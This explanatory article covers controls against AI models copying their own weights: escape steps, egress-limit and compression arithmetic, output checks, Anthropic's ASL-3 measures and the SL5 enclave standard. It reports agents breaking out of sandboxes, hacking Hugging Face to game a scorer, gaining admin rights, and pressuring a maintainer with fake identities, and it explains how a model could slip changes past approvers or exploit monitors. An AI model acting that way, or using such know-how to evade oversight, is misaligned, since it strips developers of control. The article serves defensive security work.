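# Controls against self-exfiltration by untrusted AI models

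## What self-exfiltration is, and what controlling an untrusted model means

Self-exfiltration is when an AI model copies its own weights, or another model's, to computers outside its developer's control. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Measures against self-exfiltration include limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, sealed storage, monitoring of what models do at work, and tests in which a model plays the attacker. These measures are part of an approach called AI control, in which researchers assume that a model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and look for safeguards that work even if it is.

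As of December 2026, no developer had publicly reported that a model had copied its own weights out of the developer's systems. Developers had reported other events similar enough to be confused with this, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the weights are and where they are stored.

### Why a copy of the weights is enough

To run a language model, a computer turns the text so far into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output, so the weights hold whatever the model has learned. RAND, the American research organisation, counts all the parameters a model learns in training as weights, and describes them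 as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. Someone who steals the weights gets that product without making those investments.

To run a copy of the weights, its holder needs to know how the model's layers fit together, and needs software to do the calculations and a server with enough specialised chips. These are much easier to get than the weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and people with no connection to those developers run the models every day on their own or rented machines. A copy lacks everything the developer had placed around the original, including the filters that block dangerous requests, the logs, and the staff who can shut the model down or retrain it.

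In a passage in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike offers the rule of thumb that a developer controls a model if it is running on the developer's servers. If it is running on someone else's, the developer can contact the people who administer those machines, but they may not answer or may refuse to help, and legally owning the model does not make them act faster. Leike also thinks the loss of control is probably permanent, because copies and backups are easy to make and finding all of them is hard. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 gives some idea of how hard the search can be, even when it covers only a company's own computers. After its agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line) had got out of a test environment, OpenAI reported that all workloads of the main model family were shut down by 23 July. It then found one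 more version, which had seen little use, and stopped it on 29 July.

### What an escape would take

A model would have to complete four steps: reach the weights, move them out, find computers to run on, and keep running.

A model that works as an agent normally has no access to its own weights. In *But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter describes the likely arrangement as three separate computers. An inference server holds the weights and runs the model. A scaffold server keeps track of the agent's task, sends text to the inference server and passes on the commands that come back. An execution server carries out those commands. An agent that took over the execution server would still have to cross the company's network to reach the weights on a better-guarded machine. The commenter considers this separation almost certain. Another participant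 assumes the same but admits that it is a guess, and wants developers to be more open about it.

The next obstacle is the size of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is as much as about 300 million pages of plain text at three thousand bytes a page. An agent's ordinary output is text, and even a busy agent produces very little compared with that. A developer can therefore set an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, that allows ordinary work but makes copying the weights very slow.

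The copy then needs somewhere to run. The largest models need servers with several expensive chips, which somebody has to buy, rent or hijack. Renting takes an account, a means of payment and often some proof of identity. Such routine requirements can hinder a model. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, describes a test in which a Claude model needed an email address, which required a phone number. The model tried and failed to get the money for a phone number, but then found a free email provider and got an account anyway. To keep running for months, an escaped model would have to meet requirements like these repeatedly, pay for its servers or steal access to them, and have backups ready for when a host noticed it and shut it down.

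A defender needs to stop only one of the four steps. However, a model that manages one step is more likely to manage the next, because skill at breaking into computers helps with reaching the weights, moving them and hijacking a server. A model with a one-in-ten chance at each step would therefore complete all four more often than once in ten thousand attempts, which would be the rate if the chances were independent. The developer has good ways to block the first two steps but hardly any to block the other two once a copy is out.

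### Four events that news reports run together

In July 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described a system that "breaks free of human control" and hacks another company. That sentence combines two events and could easily lead a reader to infer a third, that the model itself had got away. A fourth event should be considered alongside these.

| Event | What happens | Can the developer still switch the model off? | Publicly reported by December 2026? |
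|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | A model gets into a computer system that belongs to someone else | Yes | Yes |
| Breakout | A model acts beyond the boundary of its environment, whether or not any weights leave | Yes, if the weights have stayed | Yes |
| Self-exfiltration | A model copies its own weights, or another model's, to computers outside its developer's control | The original, but not the copy | No |
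| Rogue internal deployment | A model runs on its developer's own computers without permission or monitoring | Yes, once the developer finds it | No, though OpenAI reported something near it |

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes nearly the same categories, which it calls breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. On 9 October 2026, Sourbut wrote that break-ins and breakouts had already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Between then and early December, no one reported weights leaving a developer.

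Breaking out of confinement and breaking into other systems often happen together, but they don't have to. OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026, when they escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what a program or model can reach) and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the Anthropic cases that IST compares with this one, a configuration mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet, and Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. The models crossed the boundary that the testers meant to set, but no working barrier stood in their way. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the agents were allowed online, so the problem was entirely what they did there, which included using fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. IST places all these cases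 at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means a fundamental compromise of the means of control.

None of these cases is evidence of a model trying to exfiltrate itself. IST interprets the agents as trying to finish their assigned task, or to appear to finish it, with no broader goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents seem to have been looking for clues about how an automated scorer would mark their work. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had over a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, so its view of their motives deserves some weight. But an agent that can break out of a sandbox to pass a test has part of the skill it would need for a worse purpose.

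Rogue internal deployment gets less press attention than escape, but it may be easier to bring about. The model could run on the developer's own chips, so it would not have to move a terabyte past an egress limit or find a server to rent. It would also be close to other valuable assets, such as the weights of other models and the systems that train new ones. In the closest reported case, on 19 July 2026, agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research cloud. The case falls narrowly short of the definition because the agents belonged to test runs that OpenAI had started itself. METR's investigation did not cover this part of the incident, so the public account comes from OpenAI, which says that it had outside advisers check its key findings.

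A lack of reports is weaker evidence than a finding that nothing happened. *But have the weights left the server* makes this complaint about the July incident and calls on OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy is running elsewhere. One commenter calls the demand a non-sequitur because they know of no disclosure or other reason to suspect that weights were lost, and argues that moving through a company's internal network would set off far more signals than escaping a sandbox. That argument about likelihood is fair, but OpenAI's critics have some reason to ask for the evidence itself, because its agents reached the open internet on 8 July and the company did not connect them with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July.

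The same discussion raises a case that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four definitions. An agent's harness, the program that steers it, could run on an outside machine and use stolen credentials to send requests to the developer's servers. The model's weights would stay on those servers, and the developer could cut off access by cancelling the credentials, but only after noticing the problem.

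### Control and alignment

Alignment research aims to build a model that would not try to escape even if it could. Control research studies which safeguards would still prevent a disaster if alignment has failed and nobody has noticed.

Banks have long used both principles. They interview applicants and check references in the hope of hiring honest people. They also require two signatures on large transfers, cap what a teller can pay out, and count the cash at the end of each day. Managers need these controls even if they suspect no one, because they can't tell from an interview who would steal. The controls protect the bank regardless of why the screening failed.

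The case for control rests on the difficulty of showing that a model is safe. Anthropic (2023) conceded in its first policy on catastrophic risks that it was generally not possible at the time to obtain affirmative evidence of a model's safety. Training can also unintentionally reinforce bad behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found some of its models had received rewards in training after exploiting parts of their environment in unintended ways, which can reinforce the habit. Another advantage of control is that developers can test it. Nobody can observe what a model would do in a situation that has not arisen, but a developer can tell a model to attack the safeguards and see whether they hold. This test, called a control evaluation, can mislead if the model attacks less well than it could.

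Critics point out that control does not make a misaligned model any less misaligned, and that a safeguard strong enough to contain this year's model may not contain next year's. Restrictions also make a model less useful. A model with no network, tools or access to company code has few ways to escape, but it is not much use for engineering work. Supporters of control mostly accept these points. They reply that safeguards need to hold for the models that exist now, while work on alignment continues, and that developers are already giving these models access to their systems.

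Control depends on deciding which models to be wary of. An untrusted model is capable enough to do serious harm if misaligned, so developers treat it as if it might be, even though it may be well aligned. A trusted model is one that its developer judges not to be a serious threat, either because it is too weak or because the developer understands it well enough. Trust here refers to how dangerous a model could be, not to the quality of its work, so a company may trust a small, old model that makes many mistakes but usually not its best one.

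This leads to two ways of using one model to watch another. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model checks what an untrusted model does, and people review a limited number of the cases it flags. In the bank, a long-serving clerk would read through a brilliant young trader's deals and take the odd-looking ones to a manager who has time for a few each day. The clerk is honest but may not understand the deals. In untrusted monitoring, the monitor is a model that might itself be misaligned, often a copy of the one it watches. This is like having a second trader check the first. She understands every deal, but she may be in on the scheme. This risk is greater with AI than with people, because two copies of a model come from the same training and probably share whatever went wrong in it. Every developer that monitors its models has to accept one of these weaknesses or combine the two methods, and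 the choice gets harder as the capability gap grows between the best models and those weak enough to trust.

### From "boxing" to containment policy

People were discussing how to confine an AI long before there were systems that needed it. Early writers called this "boxing", and many of them doubted that it would work. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that a mind much faster than its keepers would eventually give them helpful advice that also let it escape. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested whether a person could be persuaded to release an AI. He played a boxed AI in text conversations with volunteers who were confident that they would not release it, and the first two released him. He did not publish the conversations, so the result shows that such persuasion is possible but not how he did it.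 The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), treated boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do, useful as a supplement to giving it the right aims but not as a substitute. These writers mostly pictured a single powerful mind communicating with a gullible human through a narrow channel. Today's agents write and run code on networked machines as part of their job, so they are deliberately given more access to the outside world.

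Anthropic addressed self-exfiltration in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, a set of commitments that grow stricter as models become more capable. The policy distinguishes deployment risks, which come from people's use of a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Its examples of containment risks are a model that a thief could use to help produce weapons of mass destruction and a model "which autonomously escapes during internal use". The containment measures were to determine whether Anthropic could start or continue training a model, and the company committed to pausing training before a model's capabilities outpaced those measures.

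One of the two triggers for the next level of precautions was an early sign of autonomous replication, which Anthropic defined as a 50 per cent success rate across a set of test tasks. The tasks measured what a model could do if no human tried to stop it, so a model could pass them and still be far from surviving when people did try. Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its model at the time, did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of this kind. The security goal for the next level was that criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states should be unable to do so without significant expense. The policy listed a model's escape among the containment risks, but it based this security goal on human attackers.

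## Anthropic's limits on data leaving its weight servers

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the tier above its baseline, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out based on its tests. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls at the time. Many followed the established practice of other security-conscious organisations, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights. A less common control was "preliminary" egress limits on the secure computing environments that hold the weights.

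Anthropic designed these limits, like its earlier security goals, to stop human thieves. They also matter for self-exfiltration, because a cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a criminal, an employee or a model is sending the data.

### What the limits restrict

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers six kinds of attack. Five are ways of getting in or gaining wider access: compromised employee devices, tampered software from suppliers, physical break-ins, weaknesses in cloud servers, and the escalation of limited privileges. The sixth is getting the data out. Egress limits apply to this last step, so they can still work after the controls on the other five have failed. Anthropic aims to lower the limits until it is very difficult to copy the weights before anyone notices, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems.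 It expected to reach that point "over time" and did not claim to have done so in 2025.

A cap on outgoing data can help protect model weights because the weights are so large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks published in February, says the weights of the company's models take up several terabytes. Most secrets worth stealing are much smaller. A password or signing key, for example, can leave over any connection in a fraction of a second, and a cap low enough to stop it would make the connection useless. Loading the weights onto a server requires a fast connection, but a cap on outgoing data does not affect this incoming traffic.

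A cap also makes theft easier to detect. If a server's outgoing traffic is normally low and steady, a long transfer near the limit stands out. Anthropic says that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The cap slows copying even when no one is watching, which gives staff and automatic alarms more time to notice the theft. A thief who stays well below the limit to avoid an alarm needs even longer, and something else may reveal the intrusion in that time. Anthropic also says that to set the limits, its staff had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems, and that this improved detection and response more generally.

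Anthropic uses almost the same term for a different measure. In an engineering article of May 2026, it lists "egress controls" among the boundaries around the environments where its agents work. These boundaries restrict where and how an agent can act. An agent that got past them would still face the limits on the weight servers if it tried to copy its own weights.

Anthropic has said little about the limits since 2025. In February 2026 it listed them first among ten notable controls on its weights and wrote that they make large-scale copying slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than its earlier aim. They were still among the ten in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's second risk report. By then Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. In 2025 it had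 said that one of its next steps was to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some exceptions existed then, but outsiders cannot tell whether any applied to these limits.

Neither the 2025 report nor the February 2026 report gives the cap as a number. Secrecy is reasonable, since a thief who knew the number could plan around it, but it prevents outsiders from working out how long the company's real weights would take to copy.

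Anthropic presented the limits from the start as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Updates to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, show that its view of air-gapping has shifted. In May 2026 early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Isolation can reduce the data leaving a system that serves customers but cannot eliminate it, because the system still has to send them answers.

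### How long a copy would take

The protection that a cap gives is a delay, and its length depends on three quantities:

time to copy = size of weights / (outbound rate × compression)

The outbound rate is the speed at which data can leave. Compression is the factor by which the weights shrink before they leave, so a factor of 4 means that only a quarter as much data has to cross the network. The limit works if detection and response together take less time than the copying.

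As an illustration, two terabytes of model weights is 16 trillion bits, at eight bits to the byte. Copying them at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second takes about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits a second it takes 44 hours, and at 1 megabit a second it takes 185 days.

The same formula gives the cap that a developer needs. Suppose an alarm goes off an hour after the copying starts, staff take an hour to confirm that it is real, and they need another hour to cut the connection. Dividing 16 trillion bits by these three hours, or 10,800 seconds, gives about 1.5 gigabits a second. The cap must be lower than that for staff to cut the connection before the copying finishes. A slower response needs a proportionally lower cap. OpenAI took twelve days in July 2026 to connect its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the cap would have to be about 15 megabits a second to allow for a delay that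 long.

These figures assume no compression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found, in tests on small open models, that weights can be compressed by a factor of 16 or more for theft, which is further than for normal use. If a factor of 16 held for a two-terabyte model, the times would change as follows.

| Outbound rate | Time at full size | Time with 16-fold compression |
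|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 1.5 gigabits a second | 3 hours | 11 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 12 days |

A cap of 100 megabits a second, which seemed to leave plenty of time, would now let the weights out just before a three-hour response finished. The developer would need a cap of about 93 megabits a second instead of 1.5 gigabits. The compression factor may well be different for the largest models, and developers often serve models in a compact form already, so an attacker would gain less by compressing them further. But a developer cannot know in advance how well an attacker will compress the weights, so it would be unwise to set the cap on the assumption that they will leave at full size.

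Detection time is also uncertain, since some intrusions set off an alarm at once and others go unseen for months. If staff have the same chance p of noticing the copying on any given day, the chance that they miss it for T days is (1 − p)^T. With a one per cent chance a day, a copy that takes 185 days finishes unnoticed about 16 per cent of the time. If compression cuts this to 12 days, it finishes unnoticed about 89 per cent of the time. The formula slightly overstates the chance of detection over long periods, because an intruder who has gone unnoticed for a month is probably somewhere staff don't check.

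The cap requires no such guesswork, because no attacker, however capable, can send more data through a connection than it can carry. It is also far easier for staff to check that a simple limit works than to check a monitor that judges a model's behavior. This is a considerable advantage against a model that may be better at deception than the people overseeing it.

An attacker who can edit the software that enforces an egress limit can raise the limit, which is one reason for interest in the hardware-enforced limits of the stricter Security Level 5. For code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change and extra review of some changes. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves staff time and is probably harmless for most files, but Claude's review should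 not be relied on to protect a limit meant to constrain Claude. Anthropic does not say whether it treats changes to the egress limits as routine.

### Why one total cap cannot separate theft from service

A commercial service can't set its cap at zero, because it has to send text to customers. Suppose it sends a trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. At about 4 bytes each, that is 4 terabytes a day, or an average of about 370 megabits a second, and the cap has to be higher than that to allow for busy hours. Any total cap that lets this text through would also let through enough data to carry out the illustrative 2-terabyte weights twice a day.

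A theft could take longer than this implies. A thief who used the whole connection would displace every customer's answers, and customers would complain within minutes. The time therefore depends on how much of the traffic a thief could use without anyone noticing. Copying two terabytes would take five days with a tenth of the traffic and fifty days with a hundredth. Compression by a factor of 16 would reduce these times to seven and a half hours and about three days. A low cap on total traffic still helps, because it leaves less spare capacity for a thief to use on top of ordinary traffic, but nobody could detect the theft from the total if the thief's data replaced ordinary traffic.

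Alarms on unusual traffic have a related weakness. Demand for a popular service varies, so the developer has to allow for peaks or cut off paying customers at busy times. It can reduce this problem with a limit that permits short bursts but fixes the total for the day. That total still has to cover the service and rise as the business grows, while the weights of a given model stay the same size. Services that also return images, speech or video have to send far more data per customer.

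Developers can supplement the cap by checking the outputs the service sends. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) found that this could slow a theft more than 200-fold. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that some very slow leaks still escape such checks.

Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, and the company is pursuing the idea. By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype running on its live service that checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company also began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which had caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. Such a check can show that the right model produced an output but not that the model had no bad purpose in producing it, so it protects better against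 a tampered server than against a misaligned model.

Output checks also become less effective as a service produces more output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that, in the worst case, a one-terabyte model could leak in under three days from a cluster of 200,000 specialised chips working at full capacity, even with the checks in place. The estimate assumes that an attacker controls every output and that the cluster produces about 35 trillion tokens a day. At a trillion tokens a day and the same leakage per token, the theft would take about 80 days. A developer therefore needs to reassess its checks as the service grows.

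### Fast, intermediate and slow exfiltration

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of exfiltration by what people can do about them. Fast exfiltration finishes before anyone can intervene. Intermediate exfiltration takes days or weeks, so an incident team has time to detect and perhaps stop it. Slow exfiltration takes months or years, and by the end the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

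A cap on outbound data can make copying the weights take hours or days instead of minutes, which gives people time to respond. The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers at the same time. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit a second, copying two terabytes from one server would take 185 days, but an attacker who controlled all 10,000 could copy at 10 gigabits a second and finish in 27 minutes. Limits on single servers are still worthwhile because they force the attacker to take over many machines, and each further break-in is another chance for someone to notice.

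The cap only gives the developer time to respond to intermediate exfiltration. Having 44 hours instead of 27 minutes doesn't help if nobody checks the alarms over a weekend. The developer needs people on call with the authority to disconnect a server that is earning money, and it must decide in advance how strong the evidence has to be before they do. Automatic blocking is faster, but every false alarm interrupts the service. Stopping a copy partway helps a lot, because text has to pass through a model's layers in turn, and an incomplete set of weights is much less useful than a complete one.

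A cap on outbound data does little about slow exfiltration, because any limit high enough for a working service leaves room to copy the weights out gradually. The usual reason for tolerating this is that models go out of date. That makes sense when the thief is a rival company, which would gain little from a model two years behind the market. It is less convincing when the thief is the model itself. An escaped copy could do harm without being the best model available, and any knowledge it had about making biological weapons would remain dangerous after its successor came out. Age would still be a handicap, because defenders could use newer models to find the old copy. A developer can also end a slow theft without detecting it, by withdrawing the model and deleting the weights before the copy is complete.

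### What a cap cannot stop

Small secrets can leave under any practical limit. A 256-bit cryptographic key takes less than a thousandth of a second to send at 1 megabit a second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also point out that leaks too slow to be much use for copying the weights can still carry small secrets. Some of these secrets are valuable in themselves, such as customers' private data or a short description of a better training method. Others could help an attacker get the weights later. For example, someone with an administrator's credentials might raise the limit or start a transfer from another machine.

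Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, to make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's own computers. It also requires its most powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour. These measures make a leaked credential less useful, but an agent already working inside the approved network would meet the main requirement, which is that requests come from an approved location.

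An egress limit also does not prevent misuse of a model that stays on its servers. The site rud.is reports that in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including the advanced Mythos Preview. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that no weights had been involved. An egress limit would have counted the contractors' requests as ordinary traffic. It also would not hinder a rogue internal deployment.

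People with legitimate access are harder to guard against. Anthropic requires employees who need access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. This makes it harder for one person, or a program using one person's account, to reach the weights. But a network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage device, and the ASL-3 standard does not cover what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request time-limited access.

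Anthropic wrote that definition for people. By February 2026, however, it was using Claude Opus 4.6 widely in its own research, model training and security work, sometimes without a human operator. An agent with standing access to a system that processes weights would meet the definition if it were a person. It is not public whether any agent has such access, but a control against self-exfiltration has to be able to stop one that does. Unlike controls that only check the requester's identity, the egress limit would still slow such an agent down.

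The last gap concerns copies of the weights in other companies' data centres. Anthropic also offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Delivering a new model to another company's data centre can mean legitimately sending out several terabytes, and the ordinary cap does not govern any route that allows this. Once the weights arrive, their protection depends partly on the partner. In 2025 Anthropic required partners to have security controls equivalent to its own and listed nine kinds, including access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders. The list did not include egress limits, though the wording leaves open the possibility that they were also required.

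*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online forum post, argues that the companies running Claude on their own machines could extract its weights. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The post does not claim that a theft has taken place, and these companies would risk a great deal of business by trying. But commercial self-interest is not a technical limit like a cap on outbound data, and it would not restrain an outside attacker or a model that had got into a partner's systems.

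Anthropic has a growing number of sites to protect. Its August 2026 risk report, according to rud.is, said that protecting the weights will get harder, partly because of new computing capacity at providers of uneven security maturity. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platforms in them, because it was building more data centres of its own. The time needed to copy the weights depends mostly on the weakest site. If every site but one limited outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, and the remaining site allowed 10 gigabits, an attacker able to choose between them could copy two terabytes in 27 minutes.

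## Security Level 5: keeping weights in sealed enclaves

Whether a control is strong enough depends on whom it has to stop. A bandwidth cap that leaves staff three hours to react may stop a lone criminal, but not an intelligence agency that has spent a year learning to disable the alarms. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels (SLs) for model weights and defined each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level would probably stop.

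| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying the weights hard, two independent layers of security |
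| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty specialists and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. The specialists largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Companies still seem to be well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading ones at roughly SL3.

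A model does not fit on this scale because RAND assumes that each class of attacker can do everything the weaker classes can. A model might have an employee's access and a state agency's skill at finding unknown software flaws, yet be unable to walk into a data centre. A company's SL3 rating is therefore weak evidence of how well it is protected from its own model.

### Turning the top level into a standard

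The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group at the Institute for Security and Technology, began work in March 2025 on what SL5 would require a developer to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out the group's first requirements in March 2026 as version 0.1, labelled a preliminary draft. The web edition was still version 0.1 after an update on 4 June, though its status was by then "Published", according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026). The standard is voluntary. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and adds them to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The team is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of the standard's authors by the research programme MATS.

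The standard assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more for internal research than as a product. The design's network therefore has no outside connections and serves no customers. RAND had likewise exempted weights in commercial use from its isolated storage, and called for more research on how to serve a model at SL5. A company that also sold access to its best model would need another copy outside the sealed network, and thieves would target that copy instead.

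The Task Force wants to contain models as well as keep out spies. Foresight Institute's profile of the group's senior director, *Lisa Thiergart* (2026), lists containing loss-of-control risks among the group's aims, to buy time for alignment research. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against states to overlap substantially with defences against models, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to models. The amount of overlap varies by control.

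### The enclave and its exits

The weights are kept in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network that occupies a single building and sits within a larger network cut off from the outside world. A Weight Enclave differs from a hardware enclave, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as an isolated environment inside a computer where data is decrypted only when a computation needs it.

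Only work that needs direct access to the weights happens in a Weight Enclave: training, running the model, fine-tuning it and studying its internals. Software must be tested and cryptographically signed before it can run there, and nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave. When a model works as a research agent, it runs in the enclave and its text comes out through a controlled interface. The experiments it writes run on confined machines in the larger network.

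This separation works about equally well against a human intruder and an agent, since taking over one of those confined machines gives neither of them the weights. The protection weakens if the model writes software for the enclave, because that software has an approved way in. The standard implies that people fully review such code, so a human thief would have to smuggle code past them. But it also expects models to handle critical security engineering, so staff may ask the model to write the code.

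Data can leave an enclave by only a few routes. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly to each other, and any transfer too big for the bandwidth cap has to travel on encrypted drives. The racks need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. This makes it harder for spies to read information from the emissions. It also makes it harder for an advanced model to communicate covertly by varying them on purpose, a possibility that Thiergart and colleagues raise.

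The outer network is a better barrier to thieves than to models. A thief who copied the weights from the enclave into the outer network would still have to get them out of the building. A model that did the same could run the copy there as a rogue internal deployment, using the machines that run experiments and less dangerous models.

### A cap that software cannot raise

The standard requires hardware to enforce the egress limit at the enclave's boundary, so neither a person nor a model that controlled every server inside could raise it with a command. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit low enough to prevent theft even if all detection fails.

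The bandwidth cap has no set figure yet and would depend on the size of the model. The design assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, which is easier to achieve when the model serves no customers. Suppose 10,000 research agents each produce 100 tokens a second, at 4 bytes a token. Together they need 32 megabits a second. At that rate, copying an uncompressed two-terabyte model would take almost six days. If nine-tenths of the text were the model's private reasoning and software in the enclave removed it, the cap could fall to 3.2 megabits a second and the copy would take 58 days.

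The standard suggests removing the reasoning for this purpose. But the reasoning may be the best evidence of what a model is trying to do, so a developer that wanted to monitor it would have to run the monitor inside the enclave too.

The specialists RAND consulted disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some said they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. An enclave that serves only internal research avoids much of this damage, though researchers who need large amounts of data from the model would still have to process it inside. Rate limits would not stop small secrets from getting out, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that people can pass on some valuable training methods in a brief conversation. A model used as a researcher would know many of these methods.

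### Two-person approval and standing access

Under two-person approval, a sensitive command runs only if two authorised people agree to it. For operations on the weights, at least one must be a custodian, a member of the most closely vetted class of staff. The standard calls for enforcing this rule technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. A thief then has to bribe, coerce or deceive two people instead of one.

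A model that tried to issue the command itself would face the same obstacle, but it could get around this by getting people to approve a harmful change that looked routine. Suppose each approver misses a well-hidden flaw one time in ten. If they check independently, both miss it one time in a hundred. If both rely on the model's summary of the change, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the second approval adds little. Two-person approval is therefore weaker against a model that prepares the changes, unless at least one approver examines them without the model's help.

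Standing access is permission that stays in force when nobody is using it. The standard does not explicitly prohibit it. Its closest rules cover people entering the building. Only custodians may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Custodians keep their clearance between visits, subject to rescreening every 13 months. RAND's SL5 benchmark is stricter because it requires supervision for everyone.

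These rules leave a human thief little time alone with the machines, but they don't restrict an agent, which never enters the room. Version 0.1 has no comparable rule for agents, which would make their credentials expire at the end of each task. Even that rule could not apply to the process that runs the model. The computation requires full access to the weights, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, so the servers need that access for as long as the model is in use.

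### The model as an insider

A human thief usually starts outside the company or with limited access inside it, and risks discovery at each step towards the weights, whereas a model already runs on the server that holds its weights, with the company's approval. The main barrier to the model copying them is the separation between that server and the machines that carry out its commands. If the model also writes the software that maintains this separation, it may be able to create a way through.

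The standard calls for AI chips that control their own memory, so that the computer they are plugged into cannot read the weights even if an attacker has taken it over. The chips would run only signed code. An attacker could still combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, and in restricting it to larger blocks of code that people have verified as a whole.

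The standard's personnel measures have no obvious counterpart for models. Custodians fill in a long background questionnaire and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving, and investigators interview them and their references. None of this would work on a model, which has no past employers to ask and no later career to restrict. A developer can record everything a model writes, test the same weights thousands of times, and decide what each copy sees, none of which it can do with an employee. But the standard's personnel rules do not cover this kind of monitoring and testing.

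### Who is outside the scope of ASL-3

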